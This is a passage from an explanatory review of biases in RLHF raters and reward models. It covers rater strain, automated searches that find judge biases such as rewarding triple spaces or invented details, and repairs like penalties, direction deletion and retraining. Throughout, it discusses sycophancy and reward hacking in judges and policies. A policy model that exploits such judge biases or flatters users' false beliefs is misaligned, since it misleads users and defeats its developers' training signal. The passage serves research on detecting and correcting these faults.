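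Combining the simulated jurors' judgments can bring the exaggeration back. If each juror votes for the answer that its real rater would be more likely to choose, a juror that leans toward confident wording will always pick the more confident of two equally good answers, and so will any jury with a majority of such jurors. Averaging the jurors' probabilities avoids this.

Jury learning also requires a record of which rater gave each label, and enough labels from each rater or from similar people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets do not reliably include rater identities. Somebody still has to choose the jury, too. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) say in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that the organisation that builds the application is responsible for explaining whose preferences count, and how much. A jury makes that choice explicit,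 but the right composition remains a matter of judgement.

### Working conditions that all raters share

A hiring test cannot detect changes that the work later causes in raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that prolonged strain could cause such changes. They distinguish a rater's state, such as mood and attention during the work, from stable traits such as political beliefs. Strain could carry over from another job, for example if raters label violent material for safety systems and then compare chatbot answers. It could also come from the comparisons themselves if many prompts concern abuse or self-harm.

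They suggest that strained raters would favour answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate the user unconditionally, and delay any practical advice. This leads to several predictions:

- A rater's preference for such answers should grow with total exposure to distressing material.
- Affected models should show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral requests for information.
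- Models trained by different workforces under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts.
- When a message might express suicidal thoughts, affected models should tend to offer support rather than a formulaic refusal.

All this is still a hypothesis. The public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and little is known about the working conditions of people who compare chatbot answers. A warm style in a finished chatbot would not prove it either, because the company may have wanted that style.

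The prediction about exposure is the most informative, but only someone with a developer's internal records can test it. If raters' choices stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis would be weaker. If their choices drifted with exposure, replacing the raters would achieve little unless their conditions also changed, so shorter sessions or less distressing material would be more promising.

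### When the person asking also rates the answers

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. Someone with a mistaken belief may state it in the prompt and then prefer the answer that confirms it, while a different rater might not share the mistake.

Developers have had raters judge replies both to their own messages and to other people's. In Anthropic's 2022 work, as Chalkidis describes it, crowdworkers wrote messages to a model and chose between two replies. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's raters mostly ranked answers to other people's requests, since customers had written about 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model.

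In an invented example, raters who hold a false belief choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and raters who don't hold it choose that answer 30% of the time. If the prompt's author holds the belief and does the rating, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons and gets a bonus of 1.39. If separate raters do it and only a fifth of them hold the belief, the agreeing answer wins 40% and gets a penalty of 0.405. If 60% of them hold it, the agreeing answer wins 60% and gets a bonus of 0.405. Separate raters would therefore help more with rare false beliefs than with common ones.

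Nobody has tested the conjecture, and Shapira and colleagues offer another explanation for sycophantic ratings. Raters may choose an agreeing answer because it seems kinder to the user, even when they know the user is wrong. Having someone other than the prompt's writer rate the answers would not remove that preference. A direct test would have prompt writers and strangers compare the same answers to prompts containing a false claim.

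A rater who didn't write the prompt, however, may misunderstand what its author wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own raters, who had to infer customers' intentions from the prompts alone. A developer could ask the author whether an answer addressed the request and ask somebody else whether it was true.

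## Are biases easier to find in a judge than in people?

Even carefully chosen raters will have biases that no screening test looked for, and training may give the judge others. The reply to the critics assumes that these biases can be found, and more easily in software than in people. Mullainathan (2019) makes this case in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* by comparing two studies he worked on.

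In one study, the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, randomly giving half of them distinctively black names and the other half distinctively white names. Résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks. The researchers had to collect advertisements every day, fax the résumés, set up phone numbers with voicemail and wait for months. The results showed that employers discriminated on average, but not which ones did.

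The other study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined a commercial algorithm that many American health systems use to choose patients for extra help. It found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones.

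This audit needed no secrecy. Mullainathan compares it to asking the algorithm "what would you do with this patient?" hundreds of thousands of times. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost. The new version reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

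*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes a legal argument that discrimination is easier to find in an algorithm than in a person. Although nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code, an auditor can run it, change one fact about an applicant and see whether the decision changes. The auditor can also examine the choices its builders had to specify: the outcome to predict, the training data and the facts to use about each applicant. A manager who hires on instinct never has to specify any of these. If the algorithm selects fewer women, the auditor can investigate whether the gap comes from one of those choices or from differences that existed before anyone applied.

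The argument that biases are easier to find in an automated judge than in people depends on access to the judge's training data and other components. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to store these and open them to examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan sets the same condition, which he calls "proper regulation", and said it did not yet exist.

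### What carries over to a judge of text

A developer can query its own judge as often as it likes, just as the researchers queried the health-care algorithm. But raters are easier to test than the employers in Mullainathan's example, so the gap between judges and people is smaller here. The employers had no reason to cooperate with him. Raters work for the developer, which already records their choices and could slip matched pairs into their ordinary work. With about 200 such pairs, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting that a panel chooses confident wording 60% of the time rather than 50%.

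The judge's advantage is much larger when the developer doesn't know what to look for. Testing 1,000 possible features on people this way would take about 200,000 comparisons, or over 6,000 hours at two minutes each. A judge could score all those pairs quickly and cheaply.

A judge may also show a bias more clearly than the people who trained it. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute describes an experiment in which participants choosing film reviews favoured their own group. A recommender algorithm trained on their choices showed more detectable bias than the choices themselves. Part of the difference could be that the algorithm removed random scatter from the choices, making an unchanged bias easier to see, as Goldberg's formulas did with clinicians' predictions.

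Researchers can also use records to find bias in people who don't cooperate. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, analysed police stops in California. A standard test, which compares the outcomes of decisions across groups, indicated discrimination against white people in a third of the large police agencies. Their own test, which also compares how often police make the decision, showed consistent evidence of discrimination against racial minorities. The conclusion can depend heavily on the statistical test when researchers have only records, because they can't rerun a stop with a different driver.

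An auditor can rerun a judge on an altered answer, but changing only one feature is harder in an answer than in a résumé. Changing the name on a résumé leaves the rest the same, whereas removing the hedges from an answer also shortens it, changes its tone and may change what it claims.

The advantage of a readable objective hardly carries over to reward models. If a hiring algorithm predicts sales revenue, an auditor can ask whether revenue is a sensible goal. A reward model's stated objective is to predict which answer the raters chose, which leaves open why they chose it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student wanted small classes, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet. The standard reward-model formula, however, treats every difference between the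 options as an equally plausible reason.

Some researchers look inside the model for the reasons behind its scores. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post, describes breaking a reward model's internal activity into recognisable features and looking for those that raise or lower the score. This method is still experimental, and most audits examine only the judge's inputs and outputs.

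### A search for unknown biases

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to suggest biases to test for in Skywork-V2-8B, a public reward model that led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. Their method requires only sending answers to the model and reading the scores.

The researchers wrote a list of 20 topics, such as Python debugging and conspiracy theories, and had a language model invent user requests about each. Several open models answered the requests, and Skywork scored the answers. Another language model then read the answers with their scores and suggested features that were more common in the high-scoring answers. The researchers didn't tell it that they were looking for biases, so that it wouldn't just list the well-known ones. They grouped the suggestions by meaning and kept one from each group.

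To test a feature, a language model made two minimal rewrites of each answer, one with the feature and one without. The feature's reward gap was the difference between Skywork's scores for the two versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reference judge, compared the same pairs. A feature counted as a bias if Skywork scored the answers with it higher on average but Claude chose them less than half the time.

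The search then ran in rounds. In each round, the researchers kept the features that best combined a high score from Skywork with a low rating from Claude, and a language model proposed variations on them for the next. After the last round, they tested the remaining features on new requests, using three rewriting models from different companies because the quirks of a single model could produce a false result. They also used a stricter threshold for statistical significance, because some features will look like biases by chance when a search tests many of them. Finally, they removed duplicates and any features they didn't think people would find undesirable.

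Seventeen candidates remained, from seven of the 20 topics. On unseen requests, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both Skywork and Claude. The threshold was strict, so the other seven may include real but weaker biases. But a developer who acted on all 17 would have spent much of the effort on unconfirmed findings.

Wang and colleagues were most surprised by a preference for triple spaces between words, which appeared on questions about the assistant's political opinions. The next table shows how the search found it.

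| Round | Feature | Skywork's reward gap | How often Claude chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The search began because one sampled answer happened to contain a typo. Skywork gave lower scores to text with typos and doubled words, so a search that stopped there would have found no bias. The final score gap was 0.41, almost the same as the 0.405 in the running example. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a prediction that 60% of people would prefer triple-spaced text.

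In another case, the search found only part of the bias. On questions about plausible-sounding events that never happened, it suggested that Skywork favoured a short quotation attributed to a named official. The researchers suspected a broader bias and wrote their own description, which covered specific invented details that are not obviously wrong. Skywork's gap for these was 2.52, which corresponds to a 93% preference, while Claude chose the answers with invented details only 15.6% of the time. The researchers recommend reading the pairs by hand, because a search may describe only a special case of the real bias.

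Biases can also depend on the topic. Skywork strongly favoured lists when users asked for how-to guides, but not across a broad mix of requests. If a judge gave confident wording a bonus of 0.405 on medical questions only, and one request in twenty was medical, the average gap would be 0.02. An audit that reported only the average would probably miss the bias.

### An unfaithful judge or biased raters?

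A judge that rewards triple spaces has a fault, but the audit doesn't show where it came from. Wang and colleagues compared Skywork with Claude, not with the people or models that labelled Skywork's training data. The judge may have departed from its raters, which is infidelity, or copied a bias of theirs, which is inherited bias. The next table separates the two in the running example, assuming neither wording deserves a bonus when two answers are equally good.

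| Raters choose confident wording | Raters' log odds | Judge's reward gap | Gap relative to raters | Gap relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 |
| 60% | 0.405 | 0.8 | 0.395 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 60% | 0.405 | 0 | −0.405 | 0 |

New choices from the same raters are enough to fill in the fourth column. They reveal the exaggeration in the second row and the judge's own preference in the third. They reveal nothing in the top row, because the judge and the raters agree. In the bottom row, a comparison with the raters would wrongly flag the one fair judge as faulty, and a developer who retrained it to match them would introduce the bias.

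The health-care algorithm belongs in the top row. In a talk at Chicago Booth, Mullainathan said that Black and white patients with the same risk score had the same average costs, so comparing the algorithm's predictions with actual costs would have shown no racial bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they also had medical evidence of how sick the patients were. The résumé experiment also had an independent standard, which was that a name shouldn't affect an applicant's chances.

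Kleinberg and Mullainathan have themselves described inherited bias in *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge et al., 2023), which argues that algorithms that learn from users' behaviour fail to reflect users' preferences when psychological biases affect that behaviour. More data on the same behaviour doesn't help, because it contains the same biases. The same limit applies to the method proposed in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, which estimates from a model's internal activity what feedback it has learned and compares the estimate with the true feedback. This can show that a model has learned the feedback incorrectly, but even a perfect match wouldn't show whether the raters were right.

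On questions with known answers, developers have an independent standard for hedging because they can check how often a model's claims are correct. Hedging every answer misinforms the reader if the model is right 99% of the time on that kind of question, and so does leaving out the hedge if it is right 60% of the time. The neutral zero in the table therefore isn't always the correct target, even for two answers with the same content, and somebody has to choose the target.

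For advice or essays, there may be no such check. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for both people and algorithms that looks for disparities between similarly qualified members of different groups. The test needs a measure of who is qualified. For most chatbot answers, the nearest equivalent is a measure of quality, which is what the developer hired the raters to provide.

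### Searching the raters' choices

A developer can also look for biases in the comparisons before training a judge. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven widely used datasets in *What's in My Human Feedback?* For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to describe the difference between two answers using a few features from a list of 32. A language model described each feature in words after reading examples, and a second model checked the description against new pairs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

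Some of the results concern confident wording. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered an answer's win rate by 14 percentage points. That is roughly the difference between winning 57% and 43% of such pairs, or a bonus of 0.28 for the direct answer. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers gained 8 points. But in PRISM, where participants discussed contentious subjects like abortion and religion, answers that asserted definitive opinions instead of staying neutral lost 8 points. The features aren't identical, but a developer who pooled these datasets would be mixing preferences that partly cancel.

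The strongest preference in LMArena, where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers, was against refusals, which lost 31 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs of answers and found that many of the refused requests were toxic and that voters had overwhelmingly chosen the less safe answer. A reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on a safety test, and one trained after they reversed the labels on 1,000 of these pairs scored 46.2%. A judge that marked down refusals would still accurately reflect LMArena's voters, so calling that a fault requires a standard of safety that doesn't come from their votes.

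The method also shows what a dataset can't measure. If both answers in every pair are equally hedged, the labels contain no evidence about hedging, and any preference the judge has about it must come from its base model or from other features. PRISM's answers mostly differed in style, tone and willingness to engage. Answers in another dataset, Community Alignment, differed more in content, probably because its creators had asked a single model for answers reflecting diverse values. A developer can check how the answers differ before paying for any labels.

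A feature that predicts raters' choices may not be the reason for them. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Judging from the examples, sustainability wasn't relevant to what people had asked. A reward model could still learn to mark down answers that emphasise sustainability, even when it is relevant.

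*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) searches comparisons with a language model instead of a sparse autoencoder. The model reads each pair along with the rater's choice and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group and has a language model apply it across the dataset. The principles that best reproduce the raters' choices form a short written "constitution".

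Findeis and colleagues looked for biases by generating 400 principles from 1,000 comparisons, picking out the suspicious ones by hand, and testing these on about 13,000 comparisons. A principle favouring overly long answers matched about 57% of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name) and 58% in PRISM. One favouring numbered lists matched 72% in PRISM. They point out that quite different constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that none of them proves what the raters were thinking.

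### What these searches miss

Wang and colleagues' definition of bias excludes any feature that the reference judge also likes. For example, the AI judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose sycophantic answers much more often than people did. If one of them had been the reference judge, the search would have treated sycophancy as a legitimate preference and discarded it. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little if the judge is capable and aligned with human values, and they inspected the final candidates themselves. But their inspection could only remove false alarms, not bring back a bias that Claude had already filtered out.

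Mullainathan said in his talk that companies, non-profit organisations and academics had built five or six algorithms like the one in the health-care case, and that all of them had the same problem. Comparing the algorithms with one another would not have revealed it, because they would have agreed.

The reference judge can also be wrong when the two judges disagree. The 17 candidates included adding notes about assumptions and edge cases to code, and suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory they believe in. Many people would want a judge to reward both. A developer could have people compare pairs for the flagged features and for a random sample of features that both models reward. At 200 comparisons per feature, this is feasible for a few dozen features but not for thousands.

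Inverse Constitutional AI uses a language model at a different step, to apply the principles, and the model's own preferences can interfere. When Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels in one dataset, GPT-4o could follow principles that contradicted its usual preferences, but GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same principles. Even without a conflict, if the model's preferences already match the raters', adding a principle barely improves its predictions, so it is hard to tell whether the principle explains anything.

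All these methods also work only for biases that can be described briefly. Movva and colleagues' named features captured, on average, 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. The remaining third could be real quality, which their features weren't designed to detect, or it could include biases that nobody has words for. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead measured how much of the variation between options a set of named dimensions covers. Ten or fifteen dimensions covered about 14–17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot answers. Much of the uncovered variation may not influence anyone's choices, but there is so much of it that it could easily include a bias.

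To test how much their search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model, such as a bonus for answers that start with "Sure". The suggestion step often found the planted feature even when they added a lot of random variation to the scores. It did worse when nearly all the sampled answers had the feature or hardly any did. This matters for confident wording because a search that sampled only from a strongly optimised policy would have few hedged answers to compare. Answers from an unoptimised model, however, may lack the features that a policy learns during training.

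Different methods also find different preferences. In Movva and colleagues' own comparison, their method found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, which had missed the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals, the strongest preference in that dataset. Since a reasonable method can miss a preference that strong, a single audit that finds no serious biases is weak evidence that a judge has none.

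### Recognising one's own bias in an algorithm

Bias may also be easier to find in software for a psychological reason. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024), participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings after seeing relevant facts, such as star ratings, and something that shouldn't matter, such as a photograph showing a driver's age or a name suggesting a host's race. They then saw a summary of either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings, and judged how much the irrelevant feature had influenced the ratings they were shown.

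Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own. This held even when the ratings were identical and the researchers had only told participants that an algorithm produced them. It also held when accurate judgements could earn a cash bonus. Participants saw no such difference in the influence of relevant features. In a final experiment, which Morewedge describes in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, participants could correct the ratings. They were more likely to do so when they believed the ratings came from an algorithm, and their corrections reduced the bias.

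Morewedge attributes this to the bias blind spot. People judge an algorithm by its results, but they judge their own decisions by what they remember thinking, and they don't remember thinking about race.

The experiments support a narrower claim than the one the reply depends on. The researchers told participants which feature might have biased the ratings, so participants were acknowledging a bias that someone else had named. They also saw as much bias in other participants' decisions as in the algorithm's. A developer auditing its raters is already looking at other people's decisions, so it would gain little from this effect. The effect would help researchers more if they write the raters' instructions and want to examine their own preferences.

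Other research suggests that people can be too trusting of algorithms. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people expect algorithms to treat everyone equally, which makes them less willing to act against possible discrimination. In the eight studies of *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company legally liable. By contrast, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people trusted algorithms less than humans, even when their assessments were identical. Public reaction therefore seems unreliable for finding a judge's biases.

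Wojtowicz and colleagues used people's self-knowledge more directly. After each choice between two options, their system described in plain language what it had inferred about the participant's preferences, and the participant could confirm or edit the description. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, these edits improved predictions of later choices, and participants preferred the resulting profiles. A rater who saw "prefers answers without hedging" might delete it, and the developer would learn that the rater doesn't endorse the preference. But if the rater thinks confident answers are better and leaves it in, the developer would still need other evidence to decide whether the rater is right.

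## Once a bias is found, can it be removed?

If an audit finds the 0.405 bonus and the developer decides that confident wording doesn't deserve it, the developer could subtract a penalty from the score, delete the matching signal inside the judge, or retrain the judge on rewritten answers. Retraining can target a bias someone has already named or biases that a second model proposes. These repairs can shrink the bias they target, but it is much less clear what a policy learns from the repaired judge.

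### Subtracting a penalty

Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from making a behaviour more common (Theorem 6). They had in mind agreement with a user's false belief, but the algebra works for any yes-or-no feature. Optimisation multiplies the odds of a confident answer by $m_1/m_0$, the ratio of the confident answers' average weight to the hedged answers'. Subtracting λ from the score of every confident answer multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, so the odds stay where they started if

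$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If this is negative, optimisation is already making confident answers rarer, so the penalty is zero. Of the policies no more confident than the starting policy, the penalty leads to the one closest (in KL divergence) to what training would otherwise have produced.

In the basic running example, the right penalty is 0.405 at every level of pressure. When answers also differ in other ways, the right penalty varies with pressure. In the earlier example where one confident answer in ten contains a glaring falsehood, it is almost zero at β = 0.1, 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.38 at β = 5. A developer who set the penalty from the average score gap, which is slightly negative in that example, would apply no penalty.

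The penalty only stops training from making a behaviour more common, so a policy that starts out agreeing with 40% of false claims will still agree with 40% afterwards. Shapira and colleagues think that a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so they propose a single one for all prompts that contain a false belief. This controls only the average rate of agreement. Suppose agreement scores 1 point higher than correction on half of these prompts and 1 point lower on the other half, and the policy starts out agreeing 50% of the time. At β = 1, training raises agreement to 73% on the first half and lowers it to 27% on the second. The average is still 50%, so the single penalty is zero.

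The penalty has not been tested. Shapira and colleagues do cite an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward, but nobody has yet measured whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

A penalty can fail under strong optimisation even if its detector is fairly accurate. Suppose the detector misses one confident answer in ten, always because of the same unusual phrasing, and the developer subtracts 0.405 from the scores of the confident answers it catches. The share of confident answers then rises from 30% to 42% at β = 5 and to 74% at β = 10. Optimisation favours the phrasing that escapes the penalty, so by β = 10 the detector misses more than 85% of confident answers, although it caught 90% of them in the starting policy's output. Agreement is probably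 harder to detect than confident wording, because it can be implicit and hard to tell from neutrality, and the developer would also have to know which users are wrong.

### Deleting a direction inside the judge

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, and the score is usually a weighted sum of the last such list. *One Bias After Another* describes a repair that edits this list just before scoring. To find the signal for hedging, the researchers gave a reward model the same answers in two wordings, "The answer is…" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". The difference between the average lists for the two wordings gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. For any new answer with list h, they then replaced h with

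$$h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

At α = 1, this removes everything that lies along p. When the score is a weighted sum, this is equivalent to penalizing hedging as detected by the judge's own internal signal, and it needs no retraining.

The researchers tried this on five reward models. Before the repair, all five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. Afterwards they penalised hedging less. They still scored the plain wording higher on questions where they ranked the unhedged answers correctly, but they scored the hedged wording higher where they ranked those answers wrongly. That is better than subtracting 0.405 from the score of every confident answer, which would treat justified and unjustified confidence alike.

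The right strength of removal differed between models. In a related test, the researchers labeled each answer "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct. Removing the whole signal raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing half left the second model at 0.35. Removal can therefore discard useful information when a reward model already uses confidence sensibly.

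Some earlier developers had accidentally overcorrected for length bias. An older reward model favoured long-winded correct answers to maths questions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to avoid a length bias, gave such answers lower scores and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. The researchers' repair reduced both the bias towards long answers and the bias against them. General accuracy fell slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The researchers' formal test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the spread among the five best models on that benchmark.

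They also tested the length repair in best-of-64 selection, on prompts they had not used to build it. Among answers to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On maths questions, the accuracy of the selected answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The method did not work for sycophancy. The researchers used only questions that each reward model could answer correctly without a hint, then added a user's wrong suggestion. The reward models sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Deleting the agreement direction could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. The reward models seem to represent both kinds of agreement similarly, so deleting one also deletes the other. *One Bias After Another* also classes a preference for the writing style of particular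 language models as too complex for this method.

### Retraining on rewritten answers

Retraining changes the judge itself, so no detector is needed afterward. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork dataset in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature and kept the original label, so the unchanged answer was still marked as better. They then mixed these pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena and fine-tuned the reward models on the combined set.

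Across the five features studied, retraining reduced the reward models' average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. It also halved the gap between how often the models and people chose the answer with the feature, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. General accuracy hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points, while for length it fell by only 3.4. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not favoured either of these features more than people did, so retraining made them favour both too little.

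This design can overcorrect because the feature loses in every new pair. In the running example, suppose a developer adds pairs in which a confident answer always loses to an equally good hedged one. Adding one new pair for every five old ones brings the confident answer's overall win rate to 50% and removes the bonus. Adding one for every two old ones brings it to 40%, which turns a bonus of 0.405 into a penalty of 0.405. In practice the rejected answers are also worse in content, which explains part of their losses, so the developer would have to find the right proportion by trial.

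Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested retraining on a wider range of biases. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, measures the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after someone adds a misleading feature, such as an impressive citation in the worse answer. In one reward model, this share was 33.3% after ordinary training and 12.2% after training that included deliberately biased examples. In another, it was 31.2% and 9.3%. For an AI judge, it fell from 20.7% to 10.8%.

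These judges may have overcorrected too. The first reward model was right on 75.5% of the original pairs and 80.5% of the pairs with a misleading feature. A judge that ignored the feature should do about equally well on both. The higher accuracy suggests that the model had learned to treat the feature as a sign of a bad answer, although the rewriting may also have made some pairs easier. For most of the biases, the worse answer in the benchmark always has the misleading feature, so the benchmark would not reveal whether a judge unfairly marks down good answers that have it.

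Zhou and colleagues also found that too much correction can make an AI judge less accurate. Using one bias-focused pair for every four ordinary ones roughly halved the judge's sensitivity to bias. Using equal numbers of each brought no further improvement (11.9%) and reduced the judge's agreement with the correct labels on a general benchmark from 61.6% to 53.2%.

### Letting a model explain the scores first

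Both retraining studies began with a list of known biases. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined retraining with a search for biases that nobody had listed. They trained a language model to read a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer and suggest which specific behaviours explained the difference. Another model tested each suggestion by adding the behaviour to the low-scoring answer and removing it from the high-scoring one. If the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it, the suggestion passed and the model that suggested it was rewarded.

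This training raised the share of suggestions that passed, but only to 38–48%, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o without it. He and colleagues then used 50 pairs of answers to identify six possible biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. One was a preference for assertive wording, such as "you should expect" instead of "you can expect". Another was a preference for precise statements of uncertainty, such as adding that the estimate holds with 80–90% confidence. The same judge can apparently reward two opposite ways of sounding credible. The second preference is a bias only if the percentage is unfounded, so a developer who trained a judge to penalize both kinds of wording might also discourage honest estimates of uncertainty.

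He and colleagues inserted biases found this way into rejected answers and fine-tuned three reward models on the resulting pairs. They also fine-tuned each model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data to show how much of the improvement came from extra training alone. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficially attractive answers.

| Reward model | Original | After ordinary data | After targeted data |
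|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data accounted for about 60–70% of each gain, and the strongest reward model gained only one point in total. On JudgeBiasBench, targeted data beat ordinary data by 5.3, 4.4 and 0.3 points across the three reward models. Two of the three scored slightly lower than the originals on JudgeBench, a test of general judging ability. Sycophancy was again hard to correct, and the Skywork model's accuracy on the sycophancy part of RewardHackBench fell from 79.5% to 77.1%.

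### How removing one bias can strengthen another

All three retraining studies tested the repaired judge on fixed sets of answers, and none trained a policy with it. To see why that matters, suppose a judge gives 1 point for a long answer and 1 point for a confident one, though neither deserves a reward. In the starting policy, half the answers are long and half are confident, but the long ones are usually hedged.

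| | Hedged | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 40% | 10% |
| Short | 10% | 40% |

At β = 1, each point multiplies an answer's weight by e, about 2.72. The four weights are 0.4e, 0.1e², 0.1 and 0.4e, which add up to 3.01. The two confident groups make up 1.83 of that, so 61% of the trained policy's answers are confident and, by symmetry, 61% are long.

Now the developer finds the length bias and removes it completely. Only confident answers get a bonus, and the weights become 0.4, 0.1e, 0.1 and 0.4e. Long answers fall from 61% to 36%, but confident answers rise from 61% to 73%. The length reward had favoured long answers, most of which were hedged, so it had partly offset the confidence reward. Long answers also end up rarer than the 50% the policy started with, although the repaired judge neither rewards nor penalises length.

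Testing the judge on matched pairs would not have predicted this, because the length bonus falls from 1 to 0 while the confidence bonus stays at 1. The effect on confidence comes from how the two features combine in the starting policy, as the next table shows for the same judge and repair.

| Long answers in the starting policy | Confident answers before and after the repair | Long answers before and after the repair |
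|---|---|---|
| 80% hedged | 61% → 73% | 61% → 36% |
| Half hedged, half confident | 73% → 73% | 73% → 50% |
| 80% confident | 83% → 73% | 83% → 64% |

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) name this problem and argue that a repair to one feature can redirect optimisation onto others correlated with it, and that the usual tests cannot show whether this has happened. Lamparth and Fein also led *One Bias After Another*, so their criticism applies to their own method.

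### Why tests of the judge can't settle it

Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by comparing the trained policy before and after the repair. They measure whether the true quality of its answers changed, and whether any unwanted feature changed other than the one the repair targeted.

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
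| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A typical repair uses a fixed set of answers to estimate how strongly a judge's score depends on a feature, then subtracts that dependence. The repaired judge therefore necessarily passes a test on the same answers. But a policy trained with the judge produces a different mix of answers, in which the score may depend on the feature again.

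Their Theorem 3.9 makes the limit precise. They construct a case where the judge, the repair, the audit distribution and the optimisation pressure stay fixed and only the starting policy varies. Depending on that policy, the result is a successful repair, a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. Every possible score on the audit distribution is identical in all four cases, because the judge and the audit answers are the same. Knowing the true quality of every audit answer, or testing more features on the audit, would not help tell the cases apart.

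The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not how common they are. A repair that passes an audit may well be fine, but a developer can't infer from the audit alone that a policy will improve. The audit is still useful for finding repairs that failed to reduce the target bias at all.

Tests that only count how often the judge ranks the better answer higher also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a repair doubled every score, the rankings would stay the same, but training would behave as if β had doubled. In the running example, the share of confident answers at β = 5 would rise from 76% to 96%.

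### A length penalty that cost accuracy

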